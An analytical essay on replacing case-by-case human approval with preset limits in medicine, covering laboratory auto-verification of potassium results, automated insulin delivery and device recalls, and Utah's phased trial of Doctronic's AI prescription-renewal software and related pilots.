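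*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the auto-verification rules at a Turkish university hospital that runs about 270,000 tests a month. The software applies all the rules at once and sends any result that breaks one to a specialist, with a note of which rule it broke. Potassium is a good example because too much or too little of it can stop the heart, and poor handling of the blood sample easily distorts the measurement.

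The analyser flags problems such as a clot in the sample or traces of the previous sample, and any flagged result is held. For quality control, staff regularly run material with a known potassium level through the analyser. If the readings fall outside statistical limits, automatic release stops.

The analyser also checks the quality of the sample, partly by estimating how red it is. Red blood cells contain far more potassium than the fluid around them, so if they burst (haemolysis), potassium leaks out and raises the reading. The software holds the result if the redness estimate, called the haemolysis index, exceeds the limit in the test manufacturer's instructions.

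The number itself must then lie within the range the machine can measure accurately, and it must not be a critical value, a level so dangerous that the laboratory has to warn the doctor. In this hospital, potassium must also lie inside the reference interval, the range found in most healthy people.

The delta check compares the result with the patient's last one, if that is no more than 90 days old. The largest percentage change that the software lets through is

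limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(*A*² + *W*²)

where *A* is the machine's own imprecision and *W* is the normal variation within one person, both in percent. The √2 is there because both results vary, and the factor 1.96 means that about 95% of the changes in a stable patient should pass. For potassium the limit comes to 14.4%, so a patient whose last result was 4.0 mmol/L can have anything from about 3.4 to 4.6 without triggering this rule.

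Other rules check for suspicious combinations of results. A potassium level above 7 with low calcium or magnesium suggests contamination with EDTA, a potassium-containing additive in some blood tubes. A potassium level above 6 with very low glucose and hardly any haemolysis suggests that the blood stood too long before testing, while its cells used up glucose and leaked potassium.

Take two invented patients, whose last results were both 4.0 three weeks ago, and a reference interval of 3.5 to 5.1:

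| Check | Clean sample, reads 4.2 | Haemolysed sample, reads 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser flags | none | none |
| Quality control | in order | in order |
| Haemolysis index | below the limit | above the limit |
| Measurable range | inside | inside |
| Critical value | no | no |
| Reference interval | inside | inside |
| Change since last result | 5% | 2.5% |
| Outcome | released | held |

Suppose the second patient's true potassium is 3.1, which is too low, and the burst cells added 1.0. The reading of 4.1 looks normal and passes every check on the number. A specialist who saw only "4.1, previously 4.0" would very probably have approved it. The haemolysis index detects the error because it measures something other than potassium. A clean sample would have read 3.1 and failed both the reference interval and the delta check.

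The specialist can now ask for a new blood sample. In Çinpolat's laboratory, a person also reviews any repeat of a held test, whatever the new result, so nobody can get a doubtful result released by rerunning the test until it passes.

### How many results nobody checks

The software at this hospital released 71% of results, but it released every result in only 21% of tubes, so a specialist still had to review at least one result from about four tubes in five. One tube is often used for many tests, and each additional test makes it more likely that at least one result will break a rule. Çinpolat cites a calculation that a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside the reference range. The median time to a result fell from 47 to 41 minutes for emergency tests and from 80 to 68 minutes for routine ones.

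Laboratories that apply such rules to a few related tests release more samples in full. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that 79% of 83,699 samples passed in the second half of 2017. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* reports that 75% of 57,488 samples sent for thyroid tests passed over three months of 2022.

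Much less is known about how many of these results were wrong. During a trial run of the thyroid system, two senior technologists rechecked 151 of the 4,540 results that had passed and found none that the software should have held. But with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, the software would have wrongly released about 850 of the 43,224 samples that passed in its first three months of regular use. Çinpolat's laboratory didn't compare human and automatic decisions on every sample it evaluated, and Çinpolat acknowledges that the rate of wrongly released results is therefore unknown.

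Human review isn't a very consistent standard either. Çinpolat mentions a study that compared seven reviewers' judgments of results with the output of a set of rules. The reviewers' agreement with the rules ranged from minimal to moderate. Since the rules were the same for all seven, the reviewers must also have differed among themselves.

Most of the results that the thyroid software held were worth a person's time. Staff examined 381 of them. The software had held only 36 of these solely because a value fell outside its preset range, and the rest needed a retest or a closer look at other information. A reviewer who finds something to do in nine cases out of ten is much more likely to stay attentive than a radiologist reading low-risk mammograms.

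Çinpolat also describes a fault in the rules themselves. At first the laboratory set the limits for potassium and similar tests slightly wider than the reference interval, to allow for measurement error. Small disturbances, such as an unstable voltage or a change in the water supply's conductivity, shifted some results by too little to trigger the delta check, and the software kept approving them. Staff noticed because they were still reviewing results by hand while testing the system, and they narrowed the limits to the reference interval.

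This only partly fixes the problem. If a disturbance raises a potassium result from 3.4 to 3.6 mmol/L, the result still passes. Averaging results from many patients would work better. If individual results typically differ from the average by 0.4 mmol/L, the average of 100 patients typically varies by only 0.04, so a shift of 0.2 stands out. Çinpolat lists the lack of such a running check as a shortcoming of the system.

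### Who answers for the rules

ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, requires authorised staff to review results before release. A separate clause covers automated release, where staff approve the release criteria instead of reviewing each result. The people responsible for authorising results must understand the criteria, and the laboratory must validate them before use, review them regularly, and verify them again after any change to the reporting system that could affect them (ISO, 2022). The laboratory must also be able to suspend automated release quickly when necessary.

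The criteria can be quite hard to understand. The system at Zhongshan Hospital had 359 rules for 60 tests, according to *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*. CLSI warns that ready-made rule sets from vendors can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous", because patients and instruments differ between laboratories. Its guideline, reaffirmed in 2025, includes periodic revalidation.

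Laboratories validate the rules by trying to make them fail. Çinpolat's laboratory tested its rules with simulated results just inside and just outside each limit, then with haemolysed and spiked samples. Over about six months, it also ran the rules on roughly 1.3 million real results, and staff corrected rules that malfunctioned. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* say that no patient results may be released automatically during this testing.

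Some limits depend on a judgement that testing cannot supply. HbA1c is a measure of average blood glucose over the past few months. *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing* compared two delta checks, one that held a result if it had changed by more than 8.5% of its previous value and one that held it if it had changed by more than 0.5 units. The second would have held results for another 1,618 patients. Choosing between them means deciding how much staff time to spend on catching a small false change. Whoever makes that choice supplies the human reasons that the tracking condition refers to, and the software then applies the choice to everyone.

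Staff can switch the rules off, but they may then have more reports than they can check by hand. *Development and implementation of an LIS based validation system for autoverification* describes a system that generates about 80,000 reports a day. Checking these by hand at 30 seconds each would take 667 hours, or 83 people working eight-hour shifts. A laboratory without spare staff would have to choose between delaying results and leaving suspect rules on. ISO requires a plan for continuing work when automatic release fails, and the plan probably has to include deciding which tests can wait.

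Switching off the automation also does not correct results already released. When quality control fails, ISO therefore requires the laboratory to stop releasing results and to evaluate the patient results since the last successful check. The time between checks limits how many patients an undetected fault can affect.

### A dose every five minutes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, and have to supply it themselves. An overdose can make them unconscious. If they get too little for many hours, their blood can become dangerously acidic, a condition called diabetic ketoacidosis.

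In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin estimates the glucose level, an algorithm uses recent readings to forecast the level and choose a dose, and a pump delivers it. The next readings show the effect, and the cycle repeats. At one decision every five minutes, the system makes 288 decisions a day, 96 of them during eight hours of sleep. Approving each one would take the wearer 48 minutes a day, even at only ten seconds per decision, and would require waking up every five minutes all night.

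The wearer and a clinician still choose several settings in advance, including the background rate of insulin, how much insulin covers a given amount of carbohydrate, and how far one unit should lower glucose. In most systems the wearer also enters each meal and confirms its dose, because insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly for the system to keep up with the rise in glucose after eating. A person therefore still approves some of the largest doses before they are given.

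Tandem's Control-IQ, for example, is a widely used algorithm that adjusts insulin within preset limits. Its original version forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead and stops the background insulin if the forecast is below 70 mg/dL. If the forecast is above 180 mg/dL, it can give 60% of the calculated correction, at most once an hour. Alarms warn of high and low glucose. If sensor readings are missing for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to the background rate that the wearer and clinician programmed.

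Sue Brown and colleagues tested this system for six months in an American randomised trial with 168 participants, published in 2019. Among those who used it, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%. The comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump but adjusted doses themselves, stayed at 59%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The comparison group had far more opportunity to approve doses but had worse glucose control. However, a trial of 168 people is too small to reveal rare device faults, for which the best evidence comes from recalls.

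### Faults that got past the limits

Some recent recalls concern safety features that stopped insulin when nothing was wrong. A pump checks for blockages in its tube and suspends delivery if it detects one. Certain Tandem Mobi pumps detected blockages that didn't exist, and delivery stayed off until the wearer acknowledged the alarm and restarted it. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by late October 2026. Earlier that year, Tandem had corrected a separate software fault in Mobi pumps, in which false warnings of motor failure stopped insulin delivery and four people were seriously injured, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *3 medical device recalls to know*.

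In other cases the pump didn't deliver the dose the algorithm had set. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* covers Omnipod 5 pods, small pumps worn on the skin, some of which had a tear in the internal tubing that let insulin leak inside the pod. Insulet, the manufacturer, had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths by mid-April 2026. An alarm didn't always sound, so the FDA told users not to rely on alarms alone. A replacement pod could also fail if it came from an affected lot. According to *FDA recall Z-1743-2026*, MiniMed pumps can deliver too much insulin when raised above the point where it enters the body, and too little when lowered.

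Faults in software and data entry can produce a wrong dose directly. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect in Tandem pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor that could trigger an unexpected automatic correction dose and cause low glucose. In 2023 Insulet corrected a fault in its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones that could drop a decimal point typed as the first character, turning .5 units into 5. A maximum dose set high enough for a large meal would allow 5 units, so it wouldn't stop this error. Requiring the wearer's approval could help, but only if the wearer reread the number before confirming. An app can also cause harm without changing the dose. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down.

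The most troubling recall for systems with preset limits involved Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors, some of which gave readings lower than the true glucose level. By January 2026 the company had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The recall involved about 3 million sensors in the United States, about half of which had expired or been used when Abbott (2025) announced it. At that point, 57 of the 736 reported severe events, and none of the deaths, were in the United States. That is about one reported severe event for every 26,000 American sensors already used or expired, though such reports usually miss some cases.

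These counts do not establish that automated delivery is more dangerous than dosing by hand. They are rarely reported with the number of people exposed, and people who inject their own insulin also use faulty sensors and make arithmetic mistakes. The FDA's description of the harm from the Libre sensors is mostly about human decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin because the reading looked low.

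### When preset limits can replace approval

Preset limits work when the system can measure what matters, feedback arrives fast enough to correct mistakes, there is a safe state to fall back on, and the rules can detect the likely errors. The laboratory and insulin systems meet these conditions to different degrees.

Laboratory and insulin systems both use numbers with a fairly clear meaning. This is a large advantage over the insurance reviews, where medical need depended on facts that a pair of codes left out. But a number still doesn't fully describe the patient. A potassium of 5.8 may be an emergency in one patient and usual for another who is on dialysis. At first, Çinpolat's laboratory couldn't set different critical values for different departments because the software didn't distinguish inpatients from outpatients.

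Feedback is the condition that insulin delivery meets best. A slightly excessive dose shows up in the glucose readings within an hour or so, and the algorithm can then give less. Each automatic dose can therefore be small, so a single bad decision usually matters little. After releasing a result, a laboratory gets no such feedback unless a doctor calls to say that the result doesn't fit the patient. The condition is even harder to meet for repeat prescriptions, which Utah is letting an AI system renew in a trial, because a wrong renewal may do no visible harm for months.

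A safe state has to stay safe until a person responds. Holding a laboratory result usually delays it by minutes, because staff are on duty to deal with it, though those minutes matter for a patient whose heart rhythm is failing. Suspending insulin is the right response to falling glucose, but it becomes dangerous if it lasts for hours. The false alarms in the Mobi pumps required a response from a person who might be asleep. Because a pump can safely stop and wait for an answer only for so long, that length of time should be one of its preset limits. When glucose readings disappear, returning to a modest background rate is safer than stopping, but a pump can't do that if it has detected a blockage.

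The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an error can look like a normal value. Suppose a wearer's glucose is 250 mg/dL but the sensor reads 75 and falling. A loop using that sensor would reduce or stop insulin just when the wearer needs more. If glucose then rises to 300 and the sensor reads 90, suspending insulin will appear to have worked. A maximum dose limit doesn't help, the high-glucose alarm stays silent, and the suspension designed to protect the wearer raises glucose further. Fast feedback doesn't help either, because it comes through the same faulty sensor.

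Asking the wearer to approve each dose wouldn't fix this, since she would see the same reading of 75. The loop has no independent way to check the sensor. A torn pod is easier to detect, because a working sensor shows that glucose isn't responding to the insulin the algorithm ordered. The FDA notes that this can trigger an alert telling the user to investigate.

Laboratories have a similar weakness when someone puts the wrong patient's name on a tube. If a patient's true potassium is 6.2 but the blood came from a healthy person, the result might be 4.3. It would pass checks on the analyser, the sample quality and the normal range. It would also pass the delta check, which compares it with the patient's last result, if that result was near 4.3. Other tests on the same tube may reveal the mistake, but a human reviewer looking at potassium alone would be no better able to detect it than the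 software.

The haemolysed sample also gave a plausible but wrong result, and the software caught it because the laboratory had a second measurement that revealed the error. Sensor wearers can get a second measurement with a finger-prick blood test. The FDA and Abbott advise using a meter when the sensor doesn't match symptoms or expectations, but that depends on noticing something wrong, and the symptoms of high glucose can come on slowly. A finger-prick at a fixed time each day would catch a large error without anyone having to suspect one first, much as laboratories routinely test material with a known value. The drawback is that most wearers have working sensors and chose them partly to avoid finger-pricks. They could reasonably disagree about whether a daily test is worth it, but those whose pumps act on the readings while they sleep have the most to gain.

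## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewal

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a person approving each one, but a mistaken renewal may go unnoticed for months, unlike a wrong insulin dose.

The company in the trial, Doctronic, runs a website where people discuss their symptoms with a chatbot and can pay to see a doctor by video. Its renewal service opened to Utah residents around the start of 2026. Physicians have so far reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and the state plans to withdraw that review in stages. The first results suggest that the software handles most requests sensibly, but the trial is too small to rule out a serious error in roughly one case in a hundred.

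### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and can't see a doctor for weeks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* describes the steps she would go through to renew her prescription. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

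The patient opens an account and verifies her identity through an outside service. Doctronic has to tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and where she can complain. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't read these details, it gives her an email address for technical support.

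Next, the software looks her up in Surescripts, a national network that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise, it asks what condition she takes the drug for, how she takes it, and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, and recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the blood tests she was due.

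The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It may renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. It escalates the case to a physician if her answers conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines or something suggests a complication, and she can ask for a physician at any point. If none of this happens, the renewal goes to her pharmacy labeled as AI-generated. The pharmacist can still send it back to a Doctronic physician. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the company charges $4.

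The photograph and the dispensing record don't depend on what the woman says, and together they are good evidence of which drug she has been taking. But the evidence about whether she should still be taking it comes almost entirely from her own account. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that Doctronic's system can't measure the blood pressure of someone who asks for lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. If a hospital doctor stopped the drug last month and she misunderstood, the old prescription may still look active in Surescripts.

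Her usual doctor might spot the mistake, but Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber. Its chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that patients are responsible for telling their doctors. The company does report each renewal to Surescripts, where a doctor who checks can find it.

### The drugs on the list

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants, diabetes drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. The state has since removed flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The list contains no controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

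The last of these exclusions is hard to reconcile with the list itself. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using regular blood tests. It also includes metformin and several statins, which the same memorandum gives as examples of drugs for which recent kidney or liver tests are relevant. The state may have meant drugs with a very narrow margin between a useful and a dangerous dose, such as lithium or warfarin, which are absent, but the description still makes the list sound more cautious than it is.

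### How the state plans to withdraw review

Published accounts disagree about the stages. Becker's Hospital Review wrote in January 2026 that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that in phase two the company will check 10% of cases. Part 3C of Schedule B in the signed agreement has neither rule:

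| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | the first 250 | every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | the next 1,000 | every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The threshold was therefore originally 250 patients, whatever drugs they took, and phase two was a full retrospective review. The state later changed the threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The document gives the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which doesn't quite match the signed text, because one patient may renew several drugs. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost at once to renew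 a second or third.

Counting by group is a real improvement. Five drugs on the list belong to the class that prevents clots. If patients asked for all 192 drugs equally often, only six or seven of 250 renewals would be for that class, and seven renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. Each group now needs 250 renewals of its own. If the state uses the list's nine classes as its groups, physicians will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list has moved to retrospective review.

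### The first five months

By May 2026 the state had released results for about five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

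| Software's decision | Physician content to renew | Physician wanted more information |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 87 | 193 |

TechTarget gives the percentages but not the number of requests, which the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) describes only as limited. If there were 250 requests, the 95% confidence interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%. With 100 requests, it would run from 83% to 96%.

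Physicians would have renewed 742 of the 1,000 requests, so a program that recommended renewing every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time without using any patient's answers. Doctronic's agreement rate was well above that, at 91%, and physicians would have renewed only 31% of the cases it escalated. Either the software can tell straightforward cases from doubtful ones, or the physicians were deferring to its judgment. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and Utah's agreement with Doctronic doesn't require physicians to judge a case before seeing the software's recommendation.

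The 65 renewals in the top right of the table deserve the most attention. Under prior approval, a physician can ask for the missing blood test before the patient gets the drug, but in phase two the pharmacy would already have the prescription. Doctronic itself rated disagreements in the early months between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the trial.

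Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) reports a higher agreement figure, with at least one of two physicians agreeing with the software in 97% of the recommended renewals. Suppose one physician approved 91 of 100 recommended renewals, and a colleague reviewed only the other nine and approved six. The total would be 97. The colleague's review can only raise the figure, because she never sees the 91 cases the first physician approved, and she might have objected to some of them. If she had reviewed all 100 and also approved 91, including the same six, both physicians would have approved only 85. The same judgements could therefore be reported as 97%, 91% or 85% agreement. The lowest figure is the most relevant to a safety check because it excludes every case to which either physician objected.

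*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, makes a better case for the software. Physicians apparently agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. It would be unfair to expect more agreement on judgement calls, such as whether a blood test from ten months ago is recent enough. But the reviewers judged each case on the information that the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about something, or the patient forgot to mention a hospital stay, two physicians reading the same answers would probably both miss the gap and agree.

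The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, whose monthly reports to the state must include the observations of its "in-house licensed physicians". A $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of a physician's time at $150 an hour, so the company probably loses money on any careful review and has a strong reason to want phase two. The agreement requires data on agreement rates but not on the time physicians spend on each case.

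### What a run without errors can prove

In its three-month status report, the state wrote that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. How reassuring that is depends on the number of cases. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The usual convention is to keep any value of *p* for which that chance is at least 5%. The highest such value is

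upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 418 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

The first two rows match Doctronic's original phases, counting one renewal per patient. Even with no serious errors in phase one, there could still be up to about 120 in the next 10,000 renewals. With none in either phase, there could be up to about 24. The actual numbers could be far lower. One serious error among the first 250 cases would raise the upper bound on the serious error rate to 1.9%.

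These bounds assume that reviewers notice every serious error. In the first Lahore trial, doctors caught very roughly six in ten of the errors researchers had planted. If Utah's reviewers caught the same share, the bounds would be about 2% after 250 cases and 0.4% after 1,250. The bounds also assume that later cases resemble earlier ones. Doctronic's proposal describes regularly updating its guidelines and feeding clinical outcomes back into training, so a clean record for one version is weaker evidence about the next.

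Sampling in phase three adds evidence very slowly. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month, physicians review 10% of them, and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. About one patient a month would get a dangerous renewal, but the sample would include one about every ten months. Physicians would need 25 years to review 30,000 cases. A monthly sample is large enough to reveal that the software has suddenly become much worse, but too small to establish that serious errors are rare.

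The state could learn faster by linking renewals to hospital records and looking closely at patients who were admitted soon afterwards. Doctronic currently has to report harm of which it "becomes aware", but a patient in hospital with internal bleeding is unlikely to think of telling the website that renewed her prescription. A second way is to provoke errors deliberately. According to the status report, an outside group tried to make the system fail and found potential vulnerabilities. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. A third way is to submit requests for invented patients who each have a good reason not to get the drug. A few hundred would test both the software and the reviewers on the cases that matter, while 250 real requests might contain only a handful of such cases.

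Demanding 30,000 clean cases for every drug would be excessive. Renewing vitamin D by mistake is unlikely to hurt anyone, so 250 cases may well be enough. But 250 seems far too few for an anticoagulant. The state's group-by-group rule lets low-risk drugs advance first, but so far it applies the same threshold to every group.

### A name on the prescription

Every renewal carries a physician's name, and still will in phase two, when no physician will have seen the case beforehand. In Section 15D of the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to discipline a clinician working for Doctronic who relies on the software "solely by being the named prescriber", as long as she doesn't interact directly with the patient or another health care provider.

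The protection covers only action by the licensing authority, and an injured patient can still sue. The state says in its FAQ that the licensing standards for these clinicians are "untouched". The standards themselves may be unchanged, but the agency that enforces them has agreed not to enforce them in this trial.

It is hard to see how such a physician could satisfy the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. She doesn't need to know how often the software is wrong, or even that a particular patient exists. The threat of losing her licence might have led her to find out, but the clause removes that threat. The clause may also discourage her from intervening because, read literally, it stops protecting her once she phones a patient to check a doubtful answer. No court seems to have interpreted the clause.

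The clause is defensible, because disciplining a physician for a decision she had no chance to review would be unfair, and it is better to admit that she isn't in control than to pretend she is. But someone else must then be in control. The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring the system, without identifying a person at the company who must understand its failures and answer for them.

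A possible solution appears in the FAQ, which describes a physician as approving each refill either directly or "through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A physician who had written that protocol, read the error reports every month and had the power to stop the software would meet the tracing condition quite well, even without seeing each case. The agreement doesn't require the named prescriber to be that physician, but adding this requirement would cost the company very little.

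### The medical board asks for a suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which oversees the state's physicians, learned of the trial only after the state had agreed to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing the programme. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the board but was speaking for himself, said officials had in effect told its members, "no, you don't have a say in it". The FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

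The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial, with the backing of eleven members. According to TechTarget's summary of the letter, the board argued that a renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused the next day. It complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting and pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. Physician review was a fair answer about the patients using the service in April, but the board was worried about software authorising renewals by itself, which the trial is meant to lead to. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

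The state made a stronger argument in its memorandum of 6 May, based on how renewals usually happen. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests, giving limited attention to each patient's recent tests and health. Pharmacists in Utah may already supply an emergency refill of many drugs, for up to 30 days in some cases, without asking the prescriber. Software that asks every patient about side effects and interactions might be safer than a hurried doctor. Patients who can't get a renewal also come to harm. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

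The memorandum concedes two weaknesses in this comparison. Precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are scarce. Pharmacists and emergency doctors also usually see the patient, and past test results matter most in long-term illness, which is mostly what Doctronic deals with. The trial has no comparison group, so even a precisely measured error rate wouldn't show whether patients are better off. It could supply one if independent physicians, with access to full medical records, judged a mixture of Doctronic's renewals and ordinary ones without knowing which were which.

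### Records, liability and riskier drugs

The most important change proposed in the same memorandum concerned medical records. These can show a new kidney disease or a drug that a specialist has stopped, while Surescripts mainly shows what pharmacies dispensed. The state considered refusing renewals unless Doctronic could obtain the patient's records or the patient accepted a free video appointment. It rejected this because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and they are among the people the service might help most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept the appointment, and document their reasons if they decline.

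That is a sensible compromise for people who have no records to share, but one of the state's reasons for it is weak. The state argued that requiring records would add only modest protection, partly because a physician already reviews every renewal. In phase two, physicians no longer review every renewal, and even in phase one they have less information to work with if the records are missing.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months for the cap to exceed $200. The terms included the malpractice clause although Becker's Hospital Review had reported that the company carried malpractice insurance holding the software to the same standard as a physician. The state proposed deleting the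 clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. It now forbids participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, according to its FAQ.

For riskier drugs, the memorandum proposed tighter preset limits:

- Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the software would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, planned procedures and drugs that interact. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and two reviews a year after that.
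- The software could not renew short tapering courses of steroids at all. Someone on long-term prednisone would see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can disturb the body's salts, the company would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

Much of this relies on evidence other than what patients remember and choose to type, which addresses the main weakness in the original design. For example, a laboratory result can reveal failing kidneys in someone who feels well.

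Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had raised concerns about accountability in March in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor greatly changes or extends a product after approval without the same scrutiny. She acknowledged in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the drugs in the trial are low risk. Mello is now an outside adviser to the state on health care AI.

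### Legion Health, Nolla and the pass mark

Utah quickly expanded the scheme, and by April 2026 it had signed an agreement with Legion Health for software that renews some psychiatric prescriptions, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The program covers stable patients who already take drugs such as common antidepressants, and it excludes benzodiazepines, antipsychotics and controlled substances. As with Doctronic, physicians review early cases closely, starting with the first 250 requests.

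Legion's rules for escalation are more specific than Doctronic's. The Utah Department of Commerce lists suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy and a request for a human as "hard stops", at which the software must hand over to a clinician. Doctronic's agreement refers to cases whose complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", although its list also includes antidepressants. An auditor would need to know what those thresholds are to check them, but could easily check whether software stops when a test patient reports being pregnant.

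Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often physicians agree with the software, but part 3C sets no minimum rate for moving to phase two. The state did set a minimum for Nolla Health, whose app examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes acne creams and gels, including for first-time patients. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Nolla must reach at least 95% agreement with reviewing physicians and miss no hard stops before it can advance.

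If the state applied the 95% standard to Doctronic, the result would depend on how agreement was counted, because the same trial produced figures of 91% and 97%. Nolla's rules are stricter than the count behind the 97%, because they require two independent physicians to approve each early prescription.

According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), full prior approval covers Nolla's first 100 patients, which is a small sample for judging the app. If the true agreement rate were only 91%, the app would still score 95 or more out of 100 by luck about one time in ten. The requirement that the app miss no hard stops is also weaker than it sounds, because only patients who should trigger one can test it. If ten of the 100 are pregnant or have severe acne, ten correct stops are compatible with a true miss rate as high as 26%. This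 may be acceptable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be a poor basis for trusting Legion's software to recognise suicidal thoughts.

Nolla's agreement includes a safeguard that would suit all these trials. After a severe adverse event or a critical failure, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, stop automated approval and return to physician review of every case. The state can therefore restore human control quickly if enough physicians are still available to review the cases.

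### Where the trial stands

The parties signed Doctronic's 12-month agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. It allows one extension of up to a year, although the state's FAQ says up to two. In late October 2026 the FAQ still described any continuation as a decision for the office to make, and there seems to be no public record of the outcome. HealthDay's article of 4 November reports that the state kept the programme, but this appears to refer to its dispute with the medical board.

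Phase two doesn't appear to have begun either. In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. In October, Origo reported that a doctor still had to approve every recommendation. The state announced in its slides an independent evaluation of the company's figures, but no findings seem to have been published. The published evidence for ending doctors' review is therefore still percentages from the company's own physicians.

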